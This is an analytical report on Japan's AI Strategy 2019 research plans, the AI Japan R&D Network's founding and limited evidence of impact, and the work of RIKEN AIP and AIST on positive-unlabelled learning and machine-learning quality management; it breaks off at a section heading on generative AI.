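# Research and development under Japan's AI Strategy 2019 and the AI Japan R&amp;D Network

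## What the 2019 strategy planned for AI research

AI Strategy 2019 is a national plan for artificial intelligence (AI) that a council of Japanese cabinet ministers adopted on 11 June 2019. It covers education, research, the use of AI in industry and public services, data infrastructure and ethics. In the research chapter, section II-2, the ministers promised to rebuild public AI research around a few national centres and to link those centres with universities through a new association, the AI Japan R&D Network. The network dates from December 2019, according to a timeline by CSIS (2025), a research institute in Washington. The ministers emphasised basic theory and AI that people can trust and whose decisions they can understand. Many of their promises are hard to hold anyone to, because although nearly all the research targets have a date and a responsible ministry, few include a number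 and none specifies a sum of money.

### Origins and oversight

An earlier government council drew up an Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy, with a roadmap for industry, in March 2017, and an action plan with deadlines followed in August 2018. In *AI Strategy 2019* (2019), the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council explained that it was starting again because companies in the United States and China were competing ever harder for supremacy in the use of big data, and Japan had fallen behind. The council was more hopeful about the contest to collect and use data on the ground, which it said had only just begun, and it based much of the plan on that hope. It focused on what it called real-world industries, such as medicine, agriculture, logistics and manufacturing, where nobody had yet gathered much of the information systematically. It left online shopping and social media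 for later study.

A group of experts wrote the first draft, the Cabinet Office's *「AI戦略」（有識者提案）* (2019), dated 15 March 2019. The ministers discussed it two weeks later (Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, *第４回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議議事録*, 2019). Yoshihide Suga, then chief cabinet secretary, chaired the council's June meeting, which lasted 16 minutes (Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, *第５回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議議事録*, 2019). The agenda was the government's wider innovation strategy, so the ministers cannot have spent long on the research chapter.

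The Cabinet Office's slides *「AIステアリングコミッティー」について* (October 2019) show who would carry out the plan. An expert meeting led by Yuichiro Anzai, an adviser to the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, made proposals to the ministers. The AI Steering Committee, led by Hiroaki Kitano, president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, sat below the expert meeting and was to write an action plan for the national centres and design the network. Kitano also belonged to the expert meeting, and the committee included Anzai, as Kitano's deputy, and the directors of the centres. People who knew the work were therefore in charge of planning it, but the centres also helped define the tasks on which others would later judge them.

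### A lag without a baseline

The research chapter opens by describing the giant internet companies, mainly American and Chinese, and worldwide competition for talent. The council wrote that Japan's AI research had begun to lag in basic matters. Researchers were slow to use big data, accumulated knowledge and computing power, and too little of their work reached practical use. Japan's economy had also shrunk relative to the world's. The council judged that it had therefore become difficult for Japan to develop the range of AI technologies alone, and that this was already contributing to delays in using AI in factories, hospitals and transport.

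The council also considered it a weakness that Japan's basic, general-purpose and applied research had developed independently. Some centres excelled in particular kinds of basic research and some public institutes had a good record in particular applications, but few activities linked the two. In their March draft, the experts had been blunter, listing a tendency to follow other people's research, from theory to development, and the absence of any engineering approach to the quality of AI. In the final text, the council instead called on researchers to quickly abandon follow-up work that loses sight of Japan's strengths, and described new engineering approaches as indispensable.

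Section II-2 of the strategy gives no evidence for this diagnosis, such as counts of papers, researchers or computers for Japan or any rival. The council did give figures comparing labour productivity internationally. In 2017, an hour of work produced $47.5 in Japan and $72.0 in the United States, at purchasing power parity. The diagnosis may well have been right, but without a starting value for the research gap, nobody can tell from the strategy alone how far the gap later closed.

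Japan was short of AI researchers, so the council wanted to attract them from abroad by having ministries issue calls for proposals and run research programmes in English. It planned to invite about 100 leading AI researchers a year, with a target date of fiscal year (FY) 2020, which ran from April 2020 to March 2021. It also wanted research institutes to share more powerful computing facilities. Because research was scattered, it wanted a network with the national centres at its core.

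### The core centres and their tasks

The council named four "core centres" at three national research bodies, each under a different ministry.

RIKEN, a large research institute under the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT), runs the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (RIKEN AIP), founded in 2016. The council assigned the center to work on theory and new basic methods.

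The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) belongs to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Its Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIST AIRC) was assigned the work of moving research into industrial use, which Japanese officials call "bridging". The centre opened on 1 May 2015 and had 80 research staff of its own in January 2019, plus 35 who also held other posts, according to a talk by its director, Tsujii (2019), in *Real-world AI*.

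The other two centres are institutes of the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), under the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). The Universal Communication Research Institute (UCRI) works on language, and the Center for Information and Neural Networks (CiNet) works on the brain. NICT had the most varied assignment, which covered translation and speech technology for visitors and residents from other Asian countries, dialogue systems that draw on very large bodies of text, and models of human cognition that might one day support "heart-to-heart communication", in the official translation.

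All the centres also had to put their results to use quickly, so the division between RIKEN, which emphasised theory, and AIST, which emphasised applications, was not strict.

This division of labour follows existing ministry boundaries. The council complained that research was scattered, yet it kept every centre where it was and added coordination. The centres' requests that autumn, recorded in the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩステアリングコミッティ―のアクションプラン策定について* (2019), show how much coordination they needed. AIST AIRC hoped for RIKEN's help with the theory of explainable AI. CiNet asked for a common scheme across ministries that would let young researchers work at all three bodies and earn a doctorate. It also asked the centres to tell one another about their seminars, so that researchers would not miss them.

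### Four programmes, and the AI Core

The council divided research into four programmes. AI Core covers basic research and general-purpose technology. A programme on real-world industry covers settings where data are inaccurate, incomplete and often insufficient, and where AI must work with sensors, robots and infrastructure. A programme on inclusion is for developing technology for people with diverse needs, though the council admitted that "inclusion technology" was not yet an established concept. The last programme funds open-ended research with no limits on its content.

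To justify open-ended research, the council argued that many disruptive innovations come from areas that nobody had made a priority. It planned the other three programmes as "strategic" work with a forecast and a direction, but also reserved a share of the money-making and inclusion themes for researchers' own ideas.

AI Core has four areas of its own:

- basic theories and technologies of AI;
- devices and computer architecture for AI;
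- Trusted Quality AI;
- system components, which range from AI that helps to make scientific discoveries to AI that works alongside people.

### Why Trusted Quality AI

Trusted Quality AI is the strategy's English label for research on privacy, bias, explanation and quality assurance. The council wanted this research to produce techniques and operating know-how for developing high-quality AI that people can rely on, and treated it as a precondition for the work on industry and inclusion.

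One reason for the research on Trusted Quality AI was ethical. In March 2019 the government had agreed on a set of principles, published in English by the Cabinet Office as *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. They rest on three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and comprise seven principles, including privacy protection and "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency". Under the privacy principle, the government called for technical mechanisms as well as rules wherever AI raises the risk of harm to individuals. Trusted Quality AI would supply the tools that such principles require, since a company cannot explain a decision to the person it affects if its own engineers cannot trace how the system reached it.

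The other reason was competitive advantage. The council did not explain this reasoning, but its other choices make it fairly clear. It had chosen to focus on medicine, manufacturing and transport, where a wrong output can injure someone and buyers will want assurance before installing a system. Elsewhere in the strategy, it told METI to propose an international standard for AI quality assurance in FY2021. If Japanese institutes learned early how to measure the quality of AI, Japanese firms might use that as a selling point and help write the rules. The two reasons can conflict, since a method that satisfies an industrial customer does not necessarily protect the people affected by the system's decisions.

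MEXT later took up the theme in its own research objective, *Trusted AI*, which cites the strategy's emphasis on it. *Trusted AI* also notes two weaknesses of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Deep learning needs large amounts of labelled training data, and its reliability, safety and explainability were in doubt.

### The targets

An appended table breaks the AI Core into individual items, each with a ministry and nearly all with a due year. Five of these items matter most for theory and trustworthy AI.

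| Area | Item | What researchers should deliver | Due | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theory | Problems beyond current deep learning | An account of how deep learning works; limited-information learning; efficient large-scale parallel search; causal inference despite hidden factors | FY2024 | MEXT |
| Trusted Quality AI | Privacy | Privacy protection that helps personal data to circulate | FY2025 | MEXT |
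| Trusted Quality AI | Bias | Theory and techniques for data, algorithms and operation that eliminate a broad range of biases | FY2025 | MEXT |
| Trusted Quality AI | Explanation | Understandable grounds for deep learning's outputs; explanations that help people to judge | FY2025 | MEXT and METI |
| Trusted Quality AI | Output quality | Methods to define an AI system's intended scope and evaluate its quality within that scope, with high-risk uses in mind | FY2025 | METI |

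The basic-theory item includes limited-information learning, which means training a classifier accurately when complete, correct labels are not available. Ordinary training uses a correct label for every example, and in fields such as medicine an expert may have to supply each one. The item also includes causal inference, which is difficult when a hidden factor influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, because the two then move together even if neither produces the other. The council wanted methods that identify the true relation despite such factors.

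Explanation is the only item in the table that two ministries share. Giving every other item to a single ministry again seems at odds with the complaint about scattered research. Explanation also overlaps with the theory item, since both called for researchers to work out the principles of deep learning, one by FY2024 and the other by FY2025.

The deadlines changed during drafting. In the March draft, the experts expected next-generation basic AI, including learning from incomplete information and causal inference, in about 2027. Three months later the date was FY2024, which ended in March 2025, and the council gave no reason for the change. MIC has until FY2040 to develop algorithms that imitate the way the brain processes information, and until FY2050 to develop a brain-like computer architecture. But it was to have AI that learns from sparse data, as the brain does, by the end of FY2019,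 less than ten months after the council adopted the plan, which suggests that work was already well under way.

### Which targets anyone could check

The organisational promises, to set up a network and a steering system in FY2019, are the easiest to verify. By June 2020 officials had judged, in the Cabinet Office's draft review *「ＡＩ戦略２０１９」フォローアップ（案）* (2020), that the first year had gone broadly to plan. In research, though, most of what was due that year was administrative, so we can learn little about the science from their judgement.

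The strategy set numerical targets for some hardware. METI was to develop AI chips with at least ten times the power efficiency of conventional technology by FY2022, and quantum computers or similar machines with at least a hundred times the efficiency by FY2027. MEXT was to develop a type of memory with more than 100 times the capacity of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, by FY2025. An assessor would still have to decide which "conventional" chip to use for comparison.

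The five items above have nothing comparable. For learning from limited information, the council asked for high accuracy but named no dataset, error rate or method for comparison. For bias, it set no test of success and did not define the biases it meant, although the Social Principles had already distinguished statistical bias in data from bias caused by social conditions or malicious intent. An assessor can show that researchers published methods on each subject, and perhaps that companies adopted them, but whether that amounts to "establishing" a technology is a matter of opinion.

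The centres' overall missions are even vaguer. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *ＡＩ戦略 2019* (2019) states that RIKEN AIP and NICT are to "aim for world top" (世界トップを狙う) in their fields, and that AIST AIRC is to lead the world as a core research institution. The council named no ranking, competitors or date. It wrote that the centres would need to make clear in which areas they meant to do the world's best research, which left them to set the standard by which they would be judged. In October the Cabinet Office repeated the same mission statements and promised a detailed development schedule by the end of March 2020, with later revisions.

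Such looseness can be defended on the grounds that basic research rarely produces results on schedule, and a narrow numerical target can push scientists towards work that raises the number. This argument fits the open-ended programme well but AI Core less so, because the council itself classed AI Core as strategic work with a set direction and attached due years to it.

Funding is the plan's most obvious gap. The Japanese original gives no yen figure for any research item, and the council did not explain how the ministries would pay for their shares. In comments the Cabinet Office collected that October, the centres reported that AI research needed ever larger computers, which their government grants could hardly cover. They used outside funds to speed up their research, but that income was not stable. They also said their salaries were so far below researchers' market value that they could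 not even begin to compete for the best people.

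## How the AI Japan R&D Network was set up and what its records show

AIST, RIKEN and NICT founded the AI Japan R&D Network in December 2019, three months before the deadline in AI Strategy 2019. Its organisers began with a narrower job than the one in the strategy, and much of the public record consists of plans, so it is hard to tell whether the network then did what the ministers wanted.

### From instruction to launch

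The ministers wanted to find and bring together Japanese talent: engineers who are good at putting systems to use, AI researchers, and people working on the underlying mathematics and information science. According to the Cabinet Office's summary in its design for the network, dated 21 October 2019, the strategy tasked the network with letting researchers exchange views on current work, brokering joint projects and staff exchanges, and supporting young researchers.

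Six ministries and the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, the government's main science policy body, were to set up the network together. METI alone was responsible for the network's secretariat, which the ministers placed at AIST because of AIST's bridging role. The secretariat was to coordinate the direction of members' AI research and arrange cooperation with industry.

The AI Steering Committee, which the Cabinet Office expected to meet every two months, discussed these arrangements. Under the Cabinet Office's draft rules for the committee, meetings were closed to the public unless the chair opened them. Officials would normally publish a summary, but the chair could withhold that too, so outsiders can learn what the committee decided more easily than why it did so.

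Under the October design, Hiroaki Kitano, who already led the committee, would also chair the network. AIST would run the secretariat with help from RIKEN and NICT. Recruitment would start around November, the network would open in December, its website would launch by the end of March 2020, and symposia would begin in the next fiscal year. Officials had not yet chosen a name.

Eight weeks later, on 16 December, AIST, RIKEN and NICT founded the network as a consortium, with AIST as host and all three as "core members". AIST's launch guide gives the date but describes the founding as still planned. The OECD's *AI JAPAN R&D NETWORK*, an entry in an online catalogue of national AI policies, confirms the date.

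This arrangement probably helped the organisers move quickly, because the same few people designed and ran the network. It also meant that Kitano chaired both the committee that set the network's tasks and the network that carried them out.

### Who could join

In its launch guide, which the Cabinet Office published, AIST called the network a "loose" association of universities and public research institutes active in AI. Besides the three core members, everyone who joined would be a "user member", entitled to take part in the network's activities and use its services.

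Only organisations could join, so a university with several AI groups had to agree on who would apply, although AIST was considering whether to allow each member more than one contact person. The membership figures are difficult to interpret because a large university with dozens of AI researchers counts once, as does a small institute with two or three.

Membership was free, and applicants did not have to commit any staff or data. Members could choose to pay part of the cost of sponsoring a conference, exhibiting at a trade fair or supporting a symposium. On the application form, which the AIST secretariat attached to a recruitment leaflet, applicants named a department, its head and a contact person, and described their research in five or six lines for the website.

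At first AIST admitted only Japanese universities and public institutes. It said in a guide that it would consider from FY2020 how companies and overseas research bodies might take part, although a diagram in the guide already showed leading companies and foreign national laboratories around the network. The delay was awkward because companies hold much of the data and know the practical problems in the real-world industries that the strategy favoured. The secretariat also had to arrange cooperation with industry without any companies as members.

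### Communication first

The Cabinet Office's October design included a diagram of the functions the network might eventually have. Its communication functions covered a common website, symposia, joint exhibition stands and links with research networks abroad. Other functions would help members form collaborations and share resources. The officials wrote that the network would begin with communication, and marked shared research data and shared computing as future possibilities. They would consider adding functions from the next fiscal year, once they had seen how the network was running.

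More ambitiously, they wanted to extend the Steering Committee's work on matters such as the research environment beyond the three centres, so that other members could use it. The diagram also showed members applying to strategic research programmes, such as the government's Moonshot programme.

By December AIST had turned the communication functions into a list of services that it was considering:

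- news of members' research on a common website and social media, for readers in Japan and abroad;
- sponsorship of international conferences, exhibition stands and the network's own symposia;
- requests for collaboration from overseas universities, and a way to send job notices to researchers abroad;
- information on government policy, budgets, projects and access to computers and data;
- discussions among researchers, including talks about possible joint projects.

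Most of these services pass on information. The first two of the five advantages AIST offered in the recruitment leaflet were publicity for the member's commitment to AI and for the member's results and events. Talks about possible projects come closest to the brokering the ministers had asked for, but AIST did not say who would bring the right people together or pay for any project that followed. Neither the guide nor the leaflet offers anything specifically for young researchers, although CiNet had asked for a scheme for them that autumn.

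There were sensible reasons to start with a website and a mailing list. Both are cheap and quick to set up, and researchers cannot work together if they do not know about one another. Sharing personal or industrial data requires legal agreements, and sharing computers requires money, which the centres had already said they lacked. The modest start would matter little if the organisers took on these harder tasks soon afterwards.

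### The first six months

In June 2020 the expert meeting reviewed the strategy's first year. Its findings appear in a revised edition of the strategy, issued in the name of the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council. According to that edition, 109 institutions had joined the network by 9 June. The experts called it a major achievement that more than 100 universities and research institutes had joined within a few months. They also wrote that the network had helped lay the groundwork for a Japanese model of AI research.

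The count of 109 institutions shows that the network existed and that many institutions wanted to be on its list. It is weak evidence of anything more, because joining was free and members gave up nothing and gained some publicity. The experts did not say how many institutions were eligible, so we cannot tell whether 109 was most of them or a small share. The experts were also not entirely independent of the network, since Kitano was one of them when he became its chair.

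The experts praised the network but were more mixed in their assessment of research as a whole. They found that work had begun on all 30 measures in the research chapter, but only 11 of the 16 due in FY2019 had gone to plan. This compared with 27 of 31 in education and 24 of 26 in the use of AI in industry and public services.

They also listed what the network should do next. Comparing that list with the strategy's requests and AIST's first services shows how much progress the organisers had made.

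| What the ministers wanted | What AIST offered at the launch | Position in June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of views on research | Website, social media and discussions | Experts wanted more use of mailing lists, online meetings and symposia |
| Brokering of joint research | Talks about possible projects; requests from overseas universities | Organisers still had to work out a plan; joint projects due in FY2020 |
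| Exchanges of staff | Job notices for researchers abroad | Organisers still had to work out a plan; exchanges due in FY2020 |
| Support for young researchers | No specific service | Organisers still had to work out a plan |
| Overseas members | AIST would consider this from FY2020 | Due in FY2020 |
| Shared computing | Information on access | Ministries pursued it as a separate measure |

A year after the ministers adopted the strategy, the organisers had yet to plan the brokering and the support for young researchers. The experts asked them to find an "efficient and effective" way to do both, but set no targets for the number of projects, exchanges or researchers. Six months is a short time to start a joint project, and the pandemic had disrupted the second half of it. The lack of results by June 2020 therefore does not count heavily against the network, but the membership figure should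 not be treated as evidence of results.

Several of the network's new tasks for FY2020 were again about communication. The experts wanted it to choose and publicise good examples of members using AI, and to compile and publish what members were doing against COVID-19. They also wanted METI to strengthen the secretariat. Another new task was to help work out a policy on the conditions that foreign researchers and students would need in Japan, including pay, sabbaticals and the working language. That could have dealt with a real obstacle, but the network could only recommend changes, which its members would have to make and pay for.

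Shared computing moved ahead outside the network. The experts gave MIC, MEXT and METI the job of expanding facilities such as ABCI, AIST's large computing system for AI, and opening them to research institutes across the country. This was reasonable, since the ministries controlled the budgets, but it removed one of the more substantial benefits the network might have offered its members.

### Events, projects and later progress reports

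Under a Cabinet Office action plan for FY2020 and FY2021, the organisers would redesign the website and use it to announce members' results, seminars, courses, vacancies and calls for proposals. They would also give researchers a place on social media to exchange views and make contacts. They planned to use AI EXPO, a trade fair, to encourage cooperation, and to support the main conferences of academic societies. For readers abroad, they would change the rules for posting articles on the site and build links with foreign AI research networks.

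The most specific international event in the plan was the second French-German-Japanese symposium on human-centred AI, which the organisers were to co-host from 16 to 20 November. The plan does not establish that the symposium took place or who attended, and even a full attendance list would show only that people met.

Crediting the network with a joint project requires knowing which members took part, what they produced and whether the network brought them together. The last is difficult to establish because Japanese universities and national institutes worked together long before 2019, so a project between two members could easily have happened without the network. A better test would be whether publications with new partners increased more among researchers at member institutions than among researchers at similar institutions that did not join.

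The government kept reporting progress in later years, but in a form that does not suit this kind of test. An annex to the 2021 edition of the strategy, 内閣府's *「ＡＩ戦略 2021」別紙*, covers progress to that point and the measures planned from FY2021. In July 2022 the Cabinet Office followed it with a report on the position at the end of that March, 内閣府's *「ＡＩ戦略 2021」の取組状況詳細* (2022). The report's table has columns for the measure, its current state and what comes next. Officials can use it to record that a symposium took place or a project started, but it has no column for the difference a measure made.

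### Companies join in 2023

In April 2023, more than three years after its launch, the network became a voluntary organisation and companies joined as new members, according to MEXT's *AI R&D in Japan*. AIST had planned to start considering company membership in FY2020. MEXT describes the network's work since the change as promoting both AI research and the use of research results.

In principle, the reorganisation brought the network closer to the strategy. Companies could now join as members, which should have helped the network find industrial partners for researchers and learn which problems mattered in practice. But MEXT does not explain the change, say how many companies joined or describe any project that came out of it. It may have reflected demand from industry or a wish to make the network less dependent on AIST, but we cannot tell which from the change of status alone.

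The OECD last updated its entry on 24 May 2023, the month after the reorganisation, yet the entry still describes a consortium of AIST, RIKEN and NICT with no private funding. It is therefore safer to read it as a description of the network's first three years. The stated objective is to promote cooperation in Japan and abroad by giving AI researchers opportunities to exchange opinions. That objective is much closer to the communication role of late 2019 than to the full list of tasks in the strategy.

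The same entry gives "No" under "Evaluated" and names no evaluation report. When the experts reviewed the network in June 2020, they checked whether people had carried out scheduled tasks but did not measure any effect on research. As of May 2023, the OECD had recorded no formal test of whether the network worked, though this does not mean that it failed. The entry also lists the annual budget as "Not applicable", so it gives no cost to weigh against the benefits.

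MEXT's account, which runs to April 2024, describes the network as still promoting collaboration. Neither MEXT nor the OECD gives a membership total for the reorganised network or covers 2025 or 2026, so its size and status in those years are unclear.

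## What the three centres produced in basic theory and trustworthy AI

The core centres have left stronger evidence of their work than the AI Japan R&D Network has, because outsiders can read their papers, try their methods and apply their guidelines. It is harder to tell how much of this work resulted from AI Strategy 2019, since RIKEN AIP's research on limited-information learning and AIST's work on AI quality both began before ministers adopted it.

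### Learning without negative examples

RIKEN researchers have worked for years on positive-unlabelled learning, a form of limited-information learning. It trains a classifier to separate positive cases from negative ones when only some of the positives have labels. An online shop, for example, knows what each customer bought, but a customer who did not buy a product may dislike it or may never have seen it. If the shop treated every unbought product as a negative example, the classifier would learn to reject some things the customer would like.

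Researchers can correct for this without finding a single negative example. They first choose a loss, which is a penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction. The average loss over all cases is the risk, and training tries to make it small. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, started from a formula that some of them had helped to develop earlier:

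R = πR_P(+) + R_U(−) − πR_P(−)

- R is the estimated risk.
- π is the share of positives among all cases, which researchers must know or estimate.
- R_P(+) is the mean loss on the labelled positives when "positive" counts as the right answer.
- R_U(−) is the mean loss on the unlabelled cases when "negative" counts as the right answer for all of them.
- R_P(−) is the mean loss on the labelled positives when "negative" counts as the right answer.

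R_U(−) is too high because it penalises the classifier for recognising the positives hidden among the unlabelled cases. These positives make up a share π of the unlabelled cases, and R_P(−) estimates their average penalty from the labelled positives. Subtracting πR_P(−) therefore leaves an estimate of the loss on the true negatives, weighted by their share.

Suppose π is 0.4 and the mean losses R_P(+), R_U(−) and R_P(−) are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The positive part of the risk is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The negative part is 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.18, so the total is 0.26. Negatives make up 60% of cases, so their estimated mean loss is 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.3, calculated without any cases labelled as negative.

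### When the estimate falls below zero

A true loss of this kind cannot be negative, but the estimate can be, because its two terms come from different samples. A large neural network can memorise the labelled positives and classify them as positive with near certainty, while still classifying most of the unlabelled cases as negative. R_P(−) then rises and R_U(−) falls. If they reach 0.95 and 0.3, the negative part is 0.3 − 0.38 = −0.08. With R_P(+) at 0.05, the total estimated risk is −0.06. Further training can lower the estimate further while the classifier gets worse on new data.

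Kiryo and colleagues replaced the negative part with max{0, R_U(−) − πR_P(−)}, so that it never falls below zero. In this example the estimated risk becomes 0.02. During training they checked the negative part on small batches, and when it fell below zero they adjusted the network to push it back up. The correction makes the estimate slightly too high on average. They proved that this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow, provided that the classifier's true loss on negatives stays above some minimum.

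They tested the method on four datasets, with 1,000 labelled positives in each. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, vehicles were the positives and animals the negatives, so π was 0.4, as in the example. The uncorrected method overfitted the training data, and the correction fixed this. On three datasets the corrected method also beat ordinary training with a few hundred labelled negatives, and on the fourth the two were about equal. It tolerated some error in π, although setting π too low did more harm than setting it too high.

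This result is solid, but the ministers cannot take credit for it. Kiryo and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and RIKEN released the paper in March 2017, more than two years before the strategy. One of them, Masashi Sugiyama, directs RIKEN AIP, so the ministers' target for limited-information learning was in a field where the centre's director was already strong. That was a sensible priority, but it also made some success likely regardless of what the plan contributed.

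*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on the non-negative formula, adapting it to data in which one class is much larger than the other. But work from RIKEN also shows that the field is unsettled. In September 2025, six months after the FY2024 deadline for basic theory, Wang, Wu and colleagues published what they described as the first benchmark of such methods, in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025). No method performed best on every dataset and measure, and some of the early, simple ones did well.

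Wang and colleagues also found problems with how researchers compared methods. Many had used labelled negatives to choose between versions of a model, although the methods are meant to work without them. Others had removed the labelled positives from the pool but assumed that the share of positives in the remainder had not changed. If 40% of cases are positive and researchers label and remove half of those, only 25% of the remaining cases are positive. A formula that assumes 40% then subtracts too much, and methods designed for an untouched pool look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues proposed a correction for this, and ways to choose a model using only positive and unlabelled data.

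By 2017, RIKEN researchers already had a technique of the kind the strategy would ask for, and they have since made it easier to compare with other methods. After the benchmark, however, Wang and colleagues recommended choosing a method case by case.

### RIKEN AIP's plans for explanation, bias and privacy

RIKEN AIP had more work to do on Trusted Quality AI. Its 2019 roadmap, which the Cabinet Office published, set out steps from FY2019 to FY2022 and beyond. Work on the principles of deep learning was to continue, but for several other projects the first step was to request funding.

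| Subject | Research that needed a budget request | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Learning from encrypted data | Theory and algorithms; tests in real settings |
| Bias | Finding the data that cause bias | Theory and algorithms; tests in real settings |
| Explanation | Evaluating hypotheses that researchers find by analysing big data | Theory and algorithms; tests in real settings |

On privacy, RIKEN AIP also planned to try out a system that lets people manage their own data, and to develop ways to anonymise data and measure how easily someone could re-identify the people in it. On bias, it planned to study ethics and law and make recommendations.

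These budget requests are the most promising place to look for an effect of the strategy. If ministries paid for projects that the centre could not otherwise have started, the ministers could fairly claim credit for the results. The roadmap does not show whether this happened, because it records only what RIKEN AIP intended to do. It also sets no targets for error rates or privacy, and no test of whether people understand an explanation.

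One later result partly meets the strategy's goal for explanation. In June 2025, according to its January-to-June newsletter, *最近の活動* (2025), RIKEN AIP announced that a group including Takayuki Okatani, one of its team leaders, had developed a system that examines a single photograph of a landslide and describes the risks in words. The system uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and RIKEN AIP expects it to help when experts are scarce after a disaster. Its descriptions are easier to act on than a risk score alone. However, the strategy asked for the grounds on which a deep-learning system reaches its output, and a fluent description of a landslide may not reflect how the system arrived at its assessment.

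In February 2025, RIKEN AIP reported that its researchers had worked with the National Cancer Center and Nagoya University to build a model that predicts whether a stomach cancer has spread to certain lymph nodes. The model uses Bayesian logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method that lets a doctor see how much weight each factor carries. For some medical decisions, this may be more useful than trying to explain a neural network afterwards, though it does not help explain deep learning itself.

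Some of the centre's work on trustworthy AI concerned problems that became pressing only after the strategy. RIKEN AIP's *2024年度の活動* records that in April 2024 the centre announced the first version of AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset for making large language models safer. Researchers from its AI Safety and Reliability Unit also worked with several universities on how to get corrections to people who believe misinformation. The ministers did not plan for these problems in 2019, though they can claim to have kept in place a centre that could work on them.

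### What the paper counts prove

RIKEN AIP publishes steadily at the main machine-learning conferences. It had 37 papers accepted at ICML 2024 and 41 at NeurIPS 2024. In the first half of 2025 it announced 29 at ICML, 30 at ICLR and 17 at AISTATS.

Expert reviewers selected these papers, so the numbers are good evidence that other specialists take RIKEN AIP's research seriously. They are also evidence of breadth, since the centre has more than 40 teams. The drop at ICML from 37 to 29 papers means little by itself, because such numbers vary from year to year.

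The paper counts do not show that RIKEN AIP reached the "world top" that the ministers asked for. Showing that would require counts for comparable institutes, adjusted for staff and funding, and some measure of how much other researchers used the work. Many authors also hold university posts. Wang, for example, belongs to both RIKEN and the University of Tokyo, and both could count the benchmark paper. The totals also do not separate papers on theory or trustworthy AI from the rest.

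In 2024 RIKEN AIP reported that Japan's health ministry had approved a system that helps doctors screen ultrasound images of fetal hearts. This approval is a better sign of practical value than another accepted paper, because a regulator outside the research community examined a specific product for a specific use. It is also closer to what the ministers meant by trustworthy AI in medicine.

### How AIST made quality something to check

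AIST took a more practical approach. Its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, first published on 30 June 2020, is for companies that build or buy systems trained on labelled data. Engineers usually check software by comparing its behaviour with a specification, but this works badly for machine learning because they do not write most of the rules the system follows.

AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (second edition, 2022) divides quality into three levels. "Quality in use" is what the user needs from the whole product. "External quality" is what the machine-learning component must contribute in safety, performance and fairness. "Internal quality" covers nine properties that developers can examine directly, such as whether the data cover the conditions the system will meet.

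One of AIST's examples is a self-driving car that must recognise traffic lights. The quality in use is that the car does not crash. For that, the component must read the lights correctly in all the conditions in which people drive. To make this checkable, developers list the conditions:

- the light is green, yellow or red;
- it is day or night;
- the weather is sunny, cloudy, lightly raining, heavily raining, snowing or foggy.

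This short list already gives 36 combinations, and AIST warns that the list is incomplete. Real systems can have thousands or millions, too many to collect pictures of each. Developers can instead make sure that the pictures include every pair of conditions, such as a red light in rain or rain at night. Here, 18 well-chosen combinations cover every pair, and the reduction grows quickly as the list gets longer.

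The developers then check whether they have enough data for each case, especially for testing. If it snows in Tokyo only once or twice a year, an ordinary collection of pictures will include few with snow. AIST advises developers to consider adding more, because a rare mistake could kill someone. For a shop's sales forecast it suggests the reverse, since overemphasising snowy days could make the forecast worse for the rest of the year.

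An auditor can now ask to see the list of conditions, the number of pictures for each case and the reasons for leaving anything out. This improves on the strategy's target for output quality. The ministers had left bias undefined. AIST pointed out that almost any useful system treats some inputs differently from others, so developers must first decide which differences are unfair.

The guideline still leaves much to judgement. AIST requires "sufficient" data but gives no general number, and a company could complete every check and still build an unsafe car. The second edition sets detailed requirements for dataset coverage at the lower levels of risk, but for the three highest of its seven safety levels AIST writes only that further requirements "should be examined". Those are the levels that matter most in the factories, hospitals and vehicles the ministers wanted to concentrate on.

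AIST was also cautious about explainable AI. It wrote in the second edition that the technology was still under research and not yet stable enough for general use. It added that even a perfect account of an algorithm's calculations might not explain how well it works in the real world. The warning matters because researchers could meet the strategy's explanation target without making systems much safer.

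### Who started the quality work, and who uses it

AIST had begun to study AI quality by about 2015 and set up its committee in 2018, according to *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* (2026), slides by Yutaka Oiwa of AIST. The committee brought together quality managers and AI developers from more than ten Japanese companies and has met almost weekly since. Its first guideline came out a year after the strategy, but the strategy probably did not prompt it, because the work was already under way. The ministers may have helped the work to continue. NEDO, METI's funding agency, commissioned it, and AIST had published four Japanese editions of the guideline by December 2023, according to AIST's list of editions.

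Konishi, Oiwa and Seo (2022) wrote in *機械学習品質マネジメントの体系化に向けて* that Japan was ahead of the world in making AI quality management systematic. All three worked at AIST and were assessing their own institute's project, so evidence that others use the guideline is more persuasive than their own claim.

In November 2020 the Fire and Disaster Management Agency and two ministries issued advice on judging the reliability of AI in oil and chemical plants, which draws on AIST's first edition. Plant owners had told officials that they could not trust AI with important equipment because nobody had sufficiently assessed its reliability, and one supplier had found it hard to convince customers that its AI was reliable. AIST had therefore addressed a problem that companies faced. Officials sent the advice to prefectures and industry groups, according to the agency's covering notice. The endorsement was not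 wholly independent, because one of the two ministries was AIST's own, METI, and the advice does not establish whether plants became safer.

AIST also trains people to use the guideline. It planned three courses and a summer camp for FY2025, according to its *AI品質マネジメント講座 第6期のご案内* (2025). Oiwa puts attendance at a little over 20 people per course, or about 60 to 70 a year. That is useful for the companies involved but small for a national programme. AIST does not require anyone to follow the guideline. Course numbers and citations do not measure how many products developers have checked against it.

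### From traffic lights to generative AI

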